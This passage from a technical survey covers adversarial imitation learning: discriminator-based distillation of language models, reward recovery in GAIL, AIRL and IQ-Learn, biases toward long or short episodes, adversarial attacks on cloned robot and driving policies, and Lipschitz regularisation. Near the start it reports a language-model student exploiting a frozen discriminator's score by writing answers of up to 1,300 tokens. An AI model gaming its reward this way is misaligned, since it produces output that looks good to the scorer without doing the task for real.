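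The frozen version used a discriminator that was trained on the answers of a fine-tuned student and then no longer updated. After about 300 steps of training on its score, the student was exploiting the score by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments), while the teacher's answers average about 330. When the discriminator kept learning, training ran for thousands of steps without this failure.

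This discriminator came from a stage when student and teacher still differed, so it did rank answers. But the student could go too far in the direction the score favoured, and a frozen discriminator cannot correct for this. The same thing happens in the two-action example, where a learner trained on the first row's discriminator without an entropy bonus ends up always choosing A.

Updating the discriminator doesn't remove every problem. The largest GAD student still wrote longer answers than the teacher, averaging 439 tokens against 329, and Ye and colleagues considered only saved versions of the student whose answers had an acceptable length. *SODA* (2026), which proposes an alternative that needs less computation, reports that GAD's training is severely unstable.

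Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, trace the instability to the way the reward shifts during training. They prove that the ideal score for an answer is log(teacher's probability / student's probability), plus a constant for each prompt. Suppose the teacher gives one kind of answer 80% of the time and another 20%, while the student does the reverse. The ideal scores then differ by log 16, or 2.77. If recent versions of the student gave the two kinds equally often, and supply half of the student answers that the discriminator compares with the teacher's, the gap falls to 2.01. The teacher's more common kind of answer still scores higher, but the reward changes less after a single update.

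In one run of standard GAD, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below one half six times, meaning it scored most of the student's answers above the teacher's. This happened once when half of each discriminator batch consisted of answers from recent steps. The student still learned only from new answers. Average scores from three judge models rose by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points.

The score can also fail to rank the student's answers long before the student matches the teacher. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that GAD's discriminator learns to separate the teacher's answers from the student's, whereas improving the student requires ranking its own answers. For a given prompt, if the average score of the student's answers stays fixed, the discriminator's loss is lowest when they all get the same score. In a GAD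 run with a 3-billion-parameter student, about 8.5% of prompts had nearly equal scores for all eight answers, and this share hardly changed during training. When scores are this close, small errors in them can decide which answers the student learns from. A penalty that spreads the scores out reduced the share to below 2%, but it does not by itself put them in the right order.

A discriminator can still be useful after training if the policy matches the expert imperfectly. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained models to reason using only expert answers. They note that once the policy is optimal, a critic that sees one answer at a time can only guess, which makes the reward noisy. Their critic therefore compares the policy's answer with the expert's and can declare a tie. On a puzzle where four numbers must be combined to make 24, their model solved 54.4%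 of problems, compared with 40.7% after fine-tuning and 57.7% for a model whose reward came from an automatic checker.

They then used the trained critic to run knockout tournaments between 16 answers to the same mathematics problem. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%, so the critic could still distinguish better answers from worse ones. Part of the gain may come from general skill at checking mathematics, because the critic and the policy are the same network and the critic generates reasoning before its verdict. Choosing among finished answers is also an easier test of the critic than training a new policy, which has many chances to exploit the critic's errors. Cai and colleagues warn that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training, so it is not one fixed reward.

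### When a reward can be recovered

Ho and Ermon's theorem suggests that GAIL finds a reward, because the cost at GAIL's saddle point is the one that inverse reinforcement learning with the regulariser ψ_GA would return.

The usefulness of this cost depends on λ, the weight on entropy. With λ = 1, the learner in the two-action example ends up choosing A about 61% of the time, because the entropy bonus pulls it towards an even split. The final costs are −0.84 for A and −0.41 for B. A new learner trained on these frozen costs with the same bonus also chooses A 61% of the time, so it reproduces the first learner but not the expert.

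As λ shrinks, the learner gets closer to the expert, but the gap between the two costs shrinks too. With λ = 0.001, the value that Ho and Ermon used on Reacher, the gap would be about 0.0014, and errors in a trained network could easily hide it. They set λ to zero on their other tasks, which makes the cost at the saddle point the same for everything the expert does. Like a reward of zero everywhere, this cost makes the expert optimal, but it also makes optimal any other policy that takes only actions the expert sometimes takes.

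Finn and colleagues showed in 2016 that a discriminator of a special form does recover a reward. AIRL applies the idea to single steps:

D(s,a) = π(a|s) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the current policy's probability of the action, and f is the function that the network learns. An ordinary discriminator has to learn how the expert compares with the learner, but this one is given the learner's probabilities, so f only has to describe the expert. In the two-action example, the best f is log 0.8 = −0.22 for A and log 0.2 = −1.61 for B, whatever the learner does. Inverse reinforcement learning found the same difference between the two, 1.39. A new learner trained on f with the entropy bonus chooses A 80% of the time, no matter when f was frozen.

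This also explains the 80% in the first row of the table. When the original learner chooses both actions equally often, log π is the same for both, so AIRL's reward differs from f only by a constant.

With more than one state, f can mix the reward for a step with the value of the states that follow, which matters when the dynamics change. Orsini and colleagues found that the special form significantly reduced imitation performance, mainly because it worked badly with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses old data.

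IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, recovers a reward without a discriminator. It learns a Q-function from the demonstrations, and both the policy and the reward follow from it. The policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q. The reward is what remains of Q after subtracting the expected value of the next state:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summed over actions

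Because one function determines both, training doesn't require a contest between two networks.

### Rewards for staying alive or ending early

Even as a training signal, the surrogate reward can encourage behaviour other than imitation. Some runs end early, for example because a robot falls over or finishes its task. The learner then stops collecting rewards, which is equivalent to earning zero at every later step. The formula for the surrogate reward determines whether the learner benefits from ending a run early.

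| Reward | Possible values | At a perfect match | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log D (GAIL) | Positive | 0.69 | Favours long runs |
| log(1−D) | Negative | −0.69 | Favours short runs |
| log(1−D) − log D (AIRL) | Either sign | 0 | Often favours short runs early in training |

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task that has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Suppose a learner does the same but returns once from state 2 to state 1 before reaching the goal. The best discriminator for this learner gives a reward of 0.69 for each move from state 1 to state 2, 1.10 for reaching the goal and zero for going back. Ignoring discounting, the expert's route earns 1.79 and the detour earns 2.48. The learner could earn even more by going back and forth forever, and a discount factor of 0.99 does not remove the problem.

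Using log(1−D) as the reward can instead make failure attractive. Suppose the expert can keep its balance indefinitely and γ = 0.99. A learner that imitates it perfectly receives −0.69 per step, or about −69 in total. A learner that falls on the first step, where D is 0.99, receives only −4.6 in total, which is a better return.

AIRL's reward is zero when the learner matches the expert, so it has no such bias once the learner is good. Early in training, however, the discriminator can easily recognise the learner's behaviour, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that learners then commonly end the run early to avoid further penalties.

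They solve this by giving the discriminator data about what happens after a run ends. They add an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end and never leaves, to both the expert's and the learner's recordings. An extra input marks this state, and all its other inputs are zero. The discriminator then learns a reward for the absorbing state, which would otherwise be zero. When the learner matches the expert perfectly, GAIL's formula gives every step a reward of 0.69, whether before or after the end, so the length of the run no longer matters.

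The change also fixes the three-state example. Over ten steps, the expert spends eight in the absorbing state and the learner with the detour spends six, so each step there now earns 0.85. Moving from state 1 to state 2 earns 0.41, and reaching the goal earns 0.69. In total, the expert's route earns 7.88 and the detour earns 6.59.

### Which reward works best

A bias towards long runs can look like successful imitation. In many simulated robot tasks, a run ends when the robot falls, so the robot learns to stay upright from any reward that is always positive, even if the discriminator is poor. This may partly explain GAIL's success on Hopper, Ant and Humanoid in 2016. It cannot explain the HalfCheetah result, because its runs have a fixed length.

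Orsini and colleagues tested how much this bias matters. In five of their ten tasks, runs could end early and longer runs tended to go with better behaviour. On these tasks, −log D did much better than the other rewards, but adding absorbing states removed its advantage, which suggests that much of it came from the bias rather than from imitating the expert.

The best reward also depended on whether the demonstrations came from a trained policy or from humans. With absorbing states, AIRL's reward did best on every task with a trained policy as the expert, and log(1−D) was only marginally worse. With human demonstrations, −log D did best. The human data covered only two tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand, opening a door and hammering a nail, so the finding may not hold more widely.

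Orsini and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the divergences to which the rewards correspond. The human demonstrators could stop when they thought they had finished, but the learner always had to act for exactly 200 steps. People also pause to think, and they don't always choose actions from the current state alone. The learner may therefore be unable to match their behaviour exactly. AIRL's reward corresponds to the reverse KL divergence, under which visiting even one state that the expert never visits incurs an infinite penalty if the discriminator is perfect. The −log D reward corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which keeps the penalty finite.

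For most tasks with artificial demonstrations, performance improved when the discriminator received actions as well as states. With human demonstrations, performance was better without actions, perhaps because the learner had to make similar movements at a different speed.

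## Kinds of perturbation and how imitation policies fare under them

A policy that matches the expert under normal conditions can still fail when conditions change. If the policy drives a car, for example, the sensors may be wrong, a gust may push the car sideways, or the tyres may wear. A policy can cope well with one of these changes and badly with another, so calling it robust means little without saying which changes it can handle.

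### What can go wrong

| Perturbation | What changes | Example for the lane-keeping car |
|---|---|---|
| Random observation noise | What the policy sees, by chance | The position sensor is off by a few centimetres, differently each time |
| Worst-case observation perturbation | What the policy sees, in the most damaging way within a size limit | An attacker feeds in the false position that causes the worst steering |
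| Physical perturbation | The true state | A gust pushes the car towards the verge |
| Dynamics shift | How actions lead to next states | Worn tyres turn the car less for the same steering angle |
| Corrupted demonstrations | The training data | Some of the recordings come from a careless driver |

After a gust, the policy receives the car's correct position, but the demonstrations may not have covered that position. The same gap in coverage causes compounding error. A false reading can make a policy choose the wrong action even if it has learned the right one for every state. A behaviour that helps in one case can hurt in the other. For example, a policy that holds the wheel still regardless of its input is unaffected by false readings but never recovers from a gust. *Adversarially Robust Imitation Learning* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests its policies under both sensory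 and physical attacks.

Interfering with a policy's actions can mimic a dynamics shift. If an opponent sometimes overrides a driving policy's steering commands, the car responds differently to those commands, much as it would on worn tyres. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (2022) uses this approach to train a variant of GAIL for changed dynamics with only one simulator.

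Corrupted demonstrations harm the policy during training, and GAIL's objective does not guard against them, because GAIL matches whatever occupancy measure the demonstrations contain. In the example with two actions, if someone relabels a tenth of the expert's A steps as B, the expert's occupancy appears to be 7.2 and 2.8 instead of 8 and 2, and a perfect imitator will choose A only 72% of the time.

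### The worst case, formally

The usual model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of the states, actions, rewards, dynamics p(s′|s,a) and discount factor. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, add an adversary ν, which replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s). They also add a set B(s) of the false states it may use, for example those in which every reading is within ε of its true value. They call the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each step runs as follows:

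1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The adversary picks ν(s) from B(s), and the policy sees only this.
3. The policy draws an action from π(a|ν(s)).
4. The environment moves to a next state drawn from p(s′|s,a), which depends on the true state.

The false reading therefore affects the car only through the action. Together, the policy and the adversary act like a single policy that receives the true state s and draws its action from π(a|ν(s)). The occupancy measure of this combined policy can be far from the expert's even if π matches the expert perfectly when its observations are correct.

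Random noise fits the older partially observable Markov decision process, in which each state produces observations with fixed probabilities. The adversary instead chooses its perturbation after the policy is fixed, so each policy faces its own worst case. Dynamics shift is modelled separately, as a robust Markov decision process, in which the policy sees the true state and the dynamics are the most harmful in a permitted set.

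For a fixed policy, the worst-case return V(s) from each state comes from repeating one update until the values settle:

V(s) ← min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a|ŝ) Σ p(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. Zhang and colleagues prove that the values converge. The exact update requires known dynamics and a manageable number of states.

Finding the best policy is harder, and there may not be one. In the two-state lane, suppose staying in the centre earns 1, everything else earns 0, γ = 0.5, and the adversary can show either state at any time. The sensible policy is to stay when the car is in the centre and move when it is at the edge. With accurate readings, this policy earns 2.0 starting from the centre. If the adversary swaps the readings, the car leaves the centre at once and then stays at the edge. The table gives the worst-case return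 of three policies.

| Policy | Starting in the centre | Starting at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the centre, move from the edge | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 2.0 | 0 |
| Stay or move at random | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A policy guarantees 2.0 from the centre only if it stays whatever the reading, but then a car that starts at the edge never leaves it. So no policy is best from both starting states. From the edge, every deterministic policy earns nothing in the worst case, and the random policy does better. Neither result is possible in an ordinary Markov decision process, where some deterministic policy is always best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues prove both results with a similar example.

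These results concern policies that react only to the current observation. A policy with memory can sometimes do better. In a grid-world example from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), an adversary could repeatedly lead the agent into a trap by shifting its apparent position by one cell. A controller with eight memory states, designed against that specific adversary, earned nearly the full reward.

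Zhang and colleagues also bound how much a policy can lose:

largest loss in value ≤ C · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) ), where C = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ] · (largest absolute reward)

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two action distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. A policy that acts almost the same on every permitted false reading therefore cannot lose much, which is a theoretical reason to prefer smooth policies. Suppose the policy draws its steering angle from a bell curve with a fixed spread of σ degrees, and its average angle changes by at most L degrees per metre. A sensor error of ε metres then produces a TV of at most Lε/(2σ). With a spread of 1 degree and an error of 0.1 metres, TV is at most 0.2 if the average angle changes by up to 4 degrees per metre. If it changes by up to 200 degrees per metre, the formula gives 10, which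 is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1.

The bound is loose in practice. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, C is about 19,800, although a policy's return, and therefore any drop in it, cannot exceed 100. The bound therefore rules out a total loss of return only if the TV stays below about 0.005.

### Why noise tests understate attacks

Noise is the easiest perturbation to test, but a policy that tolerates it may still be easy to attack. For example, suppose a policy's action is a weighted sum w·s of 17 readings, the number that the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Walker2d provide. A perturbation δ changes the action by w·δ. If δ has length ε, the change is largest when δ points in the same direction as w, and it is then ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. When δ is random, its effects on the sum mostly cancel out. The squared change averages ε²‖w‖²/17 over all directions, so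 a typical change is ε‖w‖/√17. The worst perturbation therefore changes the action √17, or about 4.1, times as much as typical noise of the same length.

The gap grows with the number of inputs, from about 9.8 for 97 inputs to about 145 for the 21,168 inputs of an 84 by 84 pixel colour image.

Many experiments limit the change in each reading to ε instead of limiting the total length of the perturbation. The largest possible shift in the action is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights, while noise spread evenly between −ε and ε typically shifts the action by ε‖w‖/√3. With 17 inputs, the largest shift is 1.7 times the typical one if only one reading affects the action, and 7.1 times if all affect it equally.

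Independent noise and an adversary can differ more in the damage they do over a whole run than in how far they shift a single action. Independent noise pushes the car left at one moment and right at the next, whereas an adversary can push it left every time. An adversary that plans ahead can also steer the car into a position where later errors do more harm. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* compares these effects for policies trained with PPO on the true reward. The table gives average scores over 50 runs.

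| Task | Inputs | No perturbation | Random noise | Largest action change | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 |

The "largest action change" attack looks for the permitted reading that most alters the policy's choice of action at each step. The learned adversary is a second network, trained by reinforcement learning to reduce the policy's total reward. All the perturbations on a given task have the same size limit. The learned adversary makes the Ant robot move backwards, whereas noise lowers the policy's score by less than a tenth, so testing with noise alone would make the policy look robust. Individual scores vary a good deal, with a standard deviation of 1,200 on Walker2d under noise.

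Even a learned adversary may miss the worst case, because its training can fail to find a strong attack. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) ran 432 versions of one such attack, with different training settings, against five agents. Settings that worked well against one defence often failed against others. Earlier evaluations used fewer adversaries, and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 30, 50 and 216 as examples. A policy that withstands a small set of attacks may still fail against one that wasn't tested.

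The learned adversary is harder to use against imitation policies because it needs a reward to reduce, and imitation is most useful when nobody has specified one. Studies of imitation policies therefore tend to look for the perturbation that most increases the policy's prediction error. This resembles the "largest action change" attack, which was consistently weaker than the learned adversary.

### Attacks on cloned robot policies

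Kalra and colleagues attacked five kinds of cloned policy that control a robot arm from camera images. They added the same pattern to every frame from both cameras, changing each pixel by at most a sixteenth of its range. They found the pattern by taking repeated gradient steps that increased the policy's training loss on the demonstrations. For comparison, they tried random patterns of the same maximum size.

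The table gives success rates on two tasks, lifting a cube and moving a drinks can into a bin. Each cell lists the rate with no perturbation, with a random pattern and with the attack. The random-pattern figures come from a separate set of runs, so small differences from the unperturbed rates mean little.

| Policy | How it chooses an action | Lift (%) | Can (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | Predicts it directly | 97 / 100 / 7 | 76 / 72 / 0 |
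| LSTM-GMM | Uses memory of earlier frames and allows for several likely actions | 95 / 41 / 0 | 90 / 83 / 5 |
| Implicit cloning | Scores sampled actions and takes the best | 76 / 76 / 69 | 2 / 2 / 1 |
| Diffusion policy | Refines random noise into a sequence of actions | 100 / 100 / 47 | 97 / 99 / 0 |
| VQ-BeT | Picks from a learned vocabulary of short movements and adjusts the result | 100 / 100 / 41 | 97 / 93 / 1 |

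The random patterns barely affected the policies, except for LSTM-GMM on the lifting task. The attack almost eliminated success on the can task and on the harder task of fitting a square nut onto a rod, where no policy succeeded more than 2% of the time. Lifting a cube requires less precise movements.

Implicit cloning looks the most robust, but only the lifting result supports this, because implicit cloning rarely moved the can successfully even without an attack. Kalra and colleagues suggest that its random sampling of actions protects it. The attack may also be poorly suited to implicit cloning, since increasing the training loss makes the demonstrated action score worse but doesn't directly control which sampled action scores best. An attack aimed at the chosen action might do more damage.

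An attacker can sometimes defeat a policy without access to it, but a policy's measured robustness still depends partly on what the attacker knows. On the can task, a pattern computed on a diffusion policy cut the plain clone's success to 1%. On the lifting task, however, a pattern computed on separately trained plain clones left success at 77%, compared with 7% for a pattern computed on the target itself.

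None of these policies practised in the environment or trained against a discriminator, so the results leave open whether adversarial imitation does any better.

### A GAIL-style policy on real driving data

Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, made a direct comparison. They trained three policies on recordings of real traffic at junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany. At each moment, a policy receives 97 numbers:

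- four describe the car's own motion;
- three describe its position and heading in the lane and the lane's curvature;
- eighty describe the ten nearest road users, with eight numbers for each;
- ten are flags showing which of those ten places are in use.

The policy uses these to predict the car's path over the next 20 time steps. Two of the policies are clones, one a feedforward network and the other a transformer. The third uses the same feedforward network as the first clone, but is trained with a discriminator that learns to distinguish predicted paths from recorded ones.

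Mohan and colleagues ran the policies live in a test car at three crossings and altered each of the 97 numbers by at most 0.05 before the policy received them. Their main attack used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to approximate the worst case. It took ten steps of 0.01 in the direction that most increased the error of the predicted path, and cut any change larger than 0.05 back to that limit.

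Without an attack, all three policies predicted paths whose last point was only 4 to 9 centimetres from the car's actual position. The table shows how many metres PGD added to this error. The means are simple averages over the crossings.

| Policy | Crossing 1 | Crossing 2 | Crossing 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned feedforward network | 5.24 | 7.93 | 5.80 | 6.32 |
| Cloned transformer | 6.73 | 5.30 | 6.75 | 6.26 |
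| GAIL-style | 5.79 | 7.91 | 5.21 | 6.30 |

The policies' means differ by only 6 centimetres, although Mohan and colleagues describe their robustness profiles as "markedly different". Each policy did best at one of the crossings, and without repeated training runs we can't tell whether these differences are more than chance. Mohan and colleagues also attribute larger errors to more complicated crossing geometry. The second crossing was the worst for both feedforward networks but the best for the transformer.

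A simpler attack, which changes every number by the full 0.05 in a single step, added an average of about 1.85 metres for each clone and 2.20 for the GAIL-style policy. The GAIL-style policy's average was higher only because of the second crossing. Mohan and colleagues conclude that adversarial imitation did not make the policy consistently more robust, and their results support this.

However, the result is weak evidence about GAIL as Ho and Ermon designed it. The GAIL-style policy learned from fixed recordings, using the same supervised loss as the clones plus a term from the discriminator. It did not get the driving practice during training that distinguishes GAIL from cloning, so it is not surprising that it behaved like a clone.

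The test was also open-loop, meaning the predictions did not steer the car. In a closed loop, a bad prediction would change the car's position and so its next readings. The policy might then correct the mistake, or the attack might push the car further off course at every step. An error of 6 metres in a predicted path does not show which would happen.

The attack also treated all 97 numbers alike, although they have different units. For the car's distance from the middle of the lane, a change of 0.05 is 5 centimetres. For the lane's curvature, if the unit is the inverse metre, the same change makes a straight road look like a bend with a radius of 20 metres. The attack even changed the flags, which are otherwise always 0 or 1. A few numbers for which 0.05 is a large change could account for much of the damage. The experiment did not include a test with random noise, which would have shown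 how sensitive the policies were to ordinary changes of this size.

### Comparisons with ordinary reinforcement learning

In several 2022 workshop papers, Korkmaz compared imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the policy trains on the true reward. *Adversarial Attacks Against Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in environments with complex observations, ordinary reinforcement learning policies were more robust to attack than policies from either imitation or inverse reinforcement learning. On Atari games, *Spectral Robustness Analysis of Deep Imitation Learning* also found ordinary policies more robust than those from inverse reinforcement learning. *The Robustness of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also by Korkmaz, examines which features make the policies vulnerable, but its abstract does not rank the methods.

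The abstracts do not name the algorithms or give the size of the difference, so they support only limited conclusions about GAIL. "Inverse reinforcement learning" could mean AIRL, which trains against a discriminator, or IQ-Learn, which does not, and "imitation learning" could mean behavioural cloning alone.

The cause of the difference would also matter. GAIL should be less affected if imitation policies are fragile because they never interact with the environment during training, since it does so as much as ordinary reinforcement learning. But it may share the weakness if the cause is that a few demonstrations give little information about most observations. Either way, matching ordinary reinforcement learning would not show that GAIL is robust, since the PPO policies that lost their entire score to a learned adversary had trained on the true reward.

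### Disturbed actions and unfamiliar states

Practice in the environment seems to help when the disturbance is physical. *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (2022) combines cloning with GAIL to learn several styles of behaviour from mixed demonstrations. One setting controls the balance between the two, and at high values the method becomes pure cloning. Under normal conditions, more weight on cloning improved the scores in every experiment but one. When random actions replaced the policy's own 20% of the time, less cloning scored better in several of the experiments.

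Another test used a simulated four-legged robot. In each demonstration the robot ran in one of six directions, but during the test the required direction changed partway through a run. With a policy trained mainly by cloning, the robot fell over on turns with acute angles. With a policy trained with GAIL, it switched between all six directions.

In both tests the policy received the true state and had to act well in situations that the demonstrations did not cover. GAIL's policy encounters such situations during training, and the discriminator rewards it for returning to the expert's behaviour. Standard GAIL training does not expose the policy to false readings of the state.

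## Lipschitz constraints on the discriminator and the stability of training

Adversarial imitation methods usually apply Lipschitz regularisation to the discriminator D, rather than the policy, to keep training stable. If D changes abruptly between almost identical state-action pairs, so does the reward, and the policy has little to learn from.

### How an unconstrained discriminator overfits

Experiments on simulated robots often provide about ten demonstrations and keep every twentieth step, which leaves around 500 of the expert's state-action pairs. A flexible discriminator can memorise these pairs, giving them a D close to 0 and all others a D close to 1, even those that hardly differ from the expert's. The reward, −log D, then has a sharp peak at each recorded pair and is almost zero elsewhere.

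Suppose the expert's car was 0.10 metres from the centre of the lane in one recorded step, and the learner's car is at 0.15 metres with the same steering. If D is 0.01 at the expert's position and 0.99 at the learner's, the reward falls from 4.6 to 0.01 within five centimetres. If the slope of D could not exceed 1 per metre, D could differ by at most 0.05 between the two positions. Values of 0.475 and 0.525, for example, would give rewards of 0.74 and 0.64, so the learner's nearly correct position would earn almost as much as the expert's.

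Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2022), in *Lipschitzness is all you need to tame off-policy generative adversarial imitation learning*, argue that these peaks pass from the reward into the Q-function and then into the policy. Methods that replay old data usually train a network to estimate Q by bootstrapping, which means that the network's target includes its own estimate for the next step:

Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ Q(s′,a′)

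A peak in the reward r raises Q at the same point, and bootstrapping carries the increase into the estimates for earlier steps. The policy shifts its actions in the direction that increases Q, so it can fit to a narrow peak. The original GAIL instead sums rewards over many steps, so a single peak has little effect. Bootstrapping also makes the target unstable, because both the reward and the estimate of Q change during training.

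A discriminator can also overfit by relying on details unrelated to skill. *PDM* (2026), which trains legged robots, describes discriminators that separate reference motions from the robot's own by a few telltale features. Conversely, according to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), an overconfident discriminator early in training can classify poor behaviour as the expert's, and the resulting spikes in reward destabilise the policy.

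### Ways to limit the slope

Weight clipping, the simplest method, limits every weight to the range from −c to c after each update. If a layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs and no weight exceeds 0.01 in size, the layer can increase the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most 0.01 × 100 = 1. But few weight matrices come near this limit. If the weights all have size 0.01 and random signs, the factor is only about 0.2, so a few such layers make the function almost flat. Blondé and colleagues cite evidence from image generation that clipping makes the network harder to train.

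Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the most that the matrix can stretch any input, so each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The Lipschitz constant of a composition of functions is at most the product of their individual constants, a rule that *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) also uses to bound its reward. The whole network therefore has a constant of at most 1 over its entire input space, provided the activation functions have slopes of at most 1.

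A gradient penalty leaves the weights alone and adds a term to the discriminator's loss:

λ · E[ (‖∇D(x)‖ − k)² ]

Here x is a state-action pair, ‖∇D(x)‖ is the slope of D at x in its steepest direction, k is the target slope and λ is the weight of the penalty. Blondé and colleagues use k = 1 and λ = 10. This version is two-sided, since it also penalises slopes below k. The one-sided version penalises only slopes above k, which is closer to the definition of Lipschitz continuity:

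λ · E[ max(0, ‖∇D(x)‖ − k)² ]

The two versions of the penalty gave similar results, so Blondé and colleagues conclude that an upper limit is enough. Neither version guarantees that the discriminator stays within the limit, because exceeding it can improve classification by more than the penalty adds to the loss. The penalty also applies only at sampled points, so the constraint is local.

The usual sampling points lie on straight lines between the expert's pairs and the learner's:

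x = u · x_learner + (1−u) · x_expert, with u drawn evenly between 0 and 1

Blondé and colleagues compared applying the penalty along lines between the expert's pairs and the learner's with applying it at points made by adding random noise to either set. All three choices helped, but the lines generally gave higher returns and steadier training. They argue that the policy needs a smooth reward on the way from its current behaviour to the expert's, and that the lines cover exactly that region, which shrinks as the policy improves. The noise had a variance of 10, while the simulated robots' observations stayed between −5 and 5, so late in training the noise often placed the penalty at points the policy would never visit again.

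They also measured how often D stayed within the slope limit at the actions the policy chose, with 1 meaning always. The score was close to 1 with the line penalty, between 0.1 and 0.7 with the noise penalty, and close to 0 without a penalty. Higher scores went with higher returns, but the training set-ups also differed, so this correlation cannot show that the slope alone made the difference.

Some methods set k to zero, which penalises any slope. *ADP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, does this only at the reference motions. Blondé and colleagues found that k = 0 worked poorly unless λ was very small.

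### When the constraint defines the distance

GAIL's theory does not require a Lipschitz constraint, but in Wasserstein adversarial imitation the constraint is part of the definition of what the policy minimises. The Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

If the expert's car is always at the centre of the lane and the learner's is always 0.5 metres away, the Wasserstein distance between their positions is 0.5. It falls to 0.1 if the learner moves to 0.1 metres from the centre. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both cases because the distributions do not overlap. The best unconstrained discriminator gives D = 1 at the learner's position in both cases, so the learner's reward stays at zero even when it moves closer to the expert.

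In practice, methods compute the distance from an equivalent formula, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality:

W(expert, π) = max over f of [ E_expert f − E_π f ], where f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1

The averages are over normalised occupancy measures. In the example, f could be minus the distance from the centre, and the learner would use f as its reward. Without the limit on f, any mismatch would make the maximum infinite, as in Ho and Ermon's formula with no regulariser. *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) derives the method from apprenticeship learning. In Ho and Ermon's terms, the set C of permitted cost functions contains every function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, instead of weighted sums of hand-chosen features. *Wasserstein Distance guided Adversarial Imitation Learning with Reward Shape Exploration* (2020) places the same condition on its reward.

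The two kinds of method are easy to confuse because both can use the same gradient penalty. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), which trains simulators instead of imitators, calls its penalty "a strict requirement" of the duality and not a stabiliser in itself. It also cites a proof that Wasserstein GANs with a gradient penalty need not converge under standard training, even when they start near the solution, so choosing a better-behaved distance does not guarantee stable training.

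The result also depends on how the distance between states is measured. Unless the inputs are rescaled, an error of 0.1 metres in position counts the same as an error of 0.1 radians in heading. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) measures distances in a learned representation of the states, taken from a value function trained beforehand on data from a random policy.

### Evidence that the penalty is necessary

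Blondé and colleagues kept GAIL's original loss and tested what the penalty adds. Their method replays old data and learns a deterministic policy through a Q-function, with −log D as the reward. They evaluated it on five simulated control tasks, from a double pendulum to the four-legged Ant. They usually used ten demonstrations and ran each experiment for 12 or 48 hours on 16 parallel workers, with five random seeds.

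Without a gradient penalty, the learner collected almost no reward on any task except the pendulum, the easiest. Spectral normalisation alone helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert's label with a random number within 0.3 of it to prevent the discriminator from making fully confident predictions, helped considerably more, but the learner still performed far worse than the expert. With the gradient penalty, the learner performed nearly as well as the expert, and adding label smoothing made little difference.

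All of these runs smoothed the Q-function directly by adding noise to the actions in its training targets, but this did not make up for the lack of a gradient penalty.

When trained on fresh data instead, the learner reached its best performance with or without the penalty. It got there sooner without the penalty on Ant and HalfCheetah, and sooner with it on Hopper, Walker2d and the humanoid. This fits the claim that bootstrapping turns peaks in the reward into a serious problem, but the two set-ups also differ in other ways. With replay, for example, the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of old policies.

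### Evidence that other methods work as well

Orsini and colleagues included the discriminator's regulariser among the choices they varied. They compared seven:

- gradient penalty;
- spectral normalisation;
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training;
- weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero;
- mixup, which trains the discriminator on blends of expert and learner pairs with blended labels;
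- a loss that treats some of the learner's behaviour as expert-like;
- a bonus for uncertain outputs.

Their ten tasks were five simulated robots that walk or run and five pairings of a hand-manipulation task with a source of demonstrations. Each agent's score was its average return over all of training, so agents that learned faster scored higher. For each regulariser, they reported the 95th percentile of scores across random combinations of the other settings, which is roughly the score someone could expect from the best of 13 such combinations.

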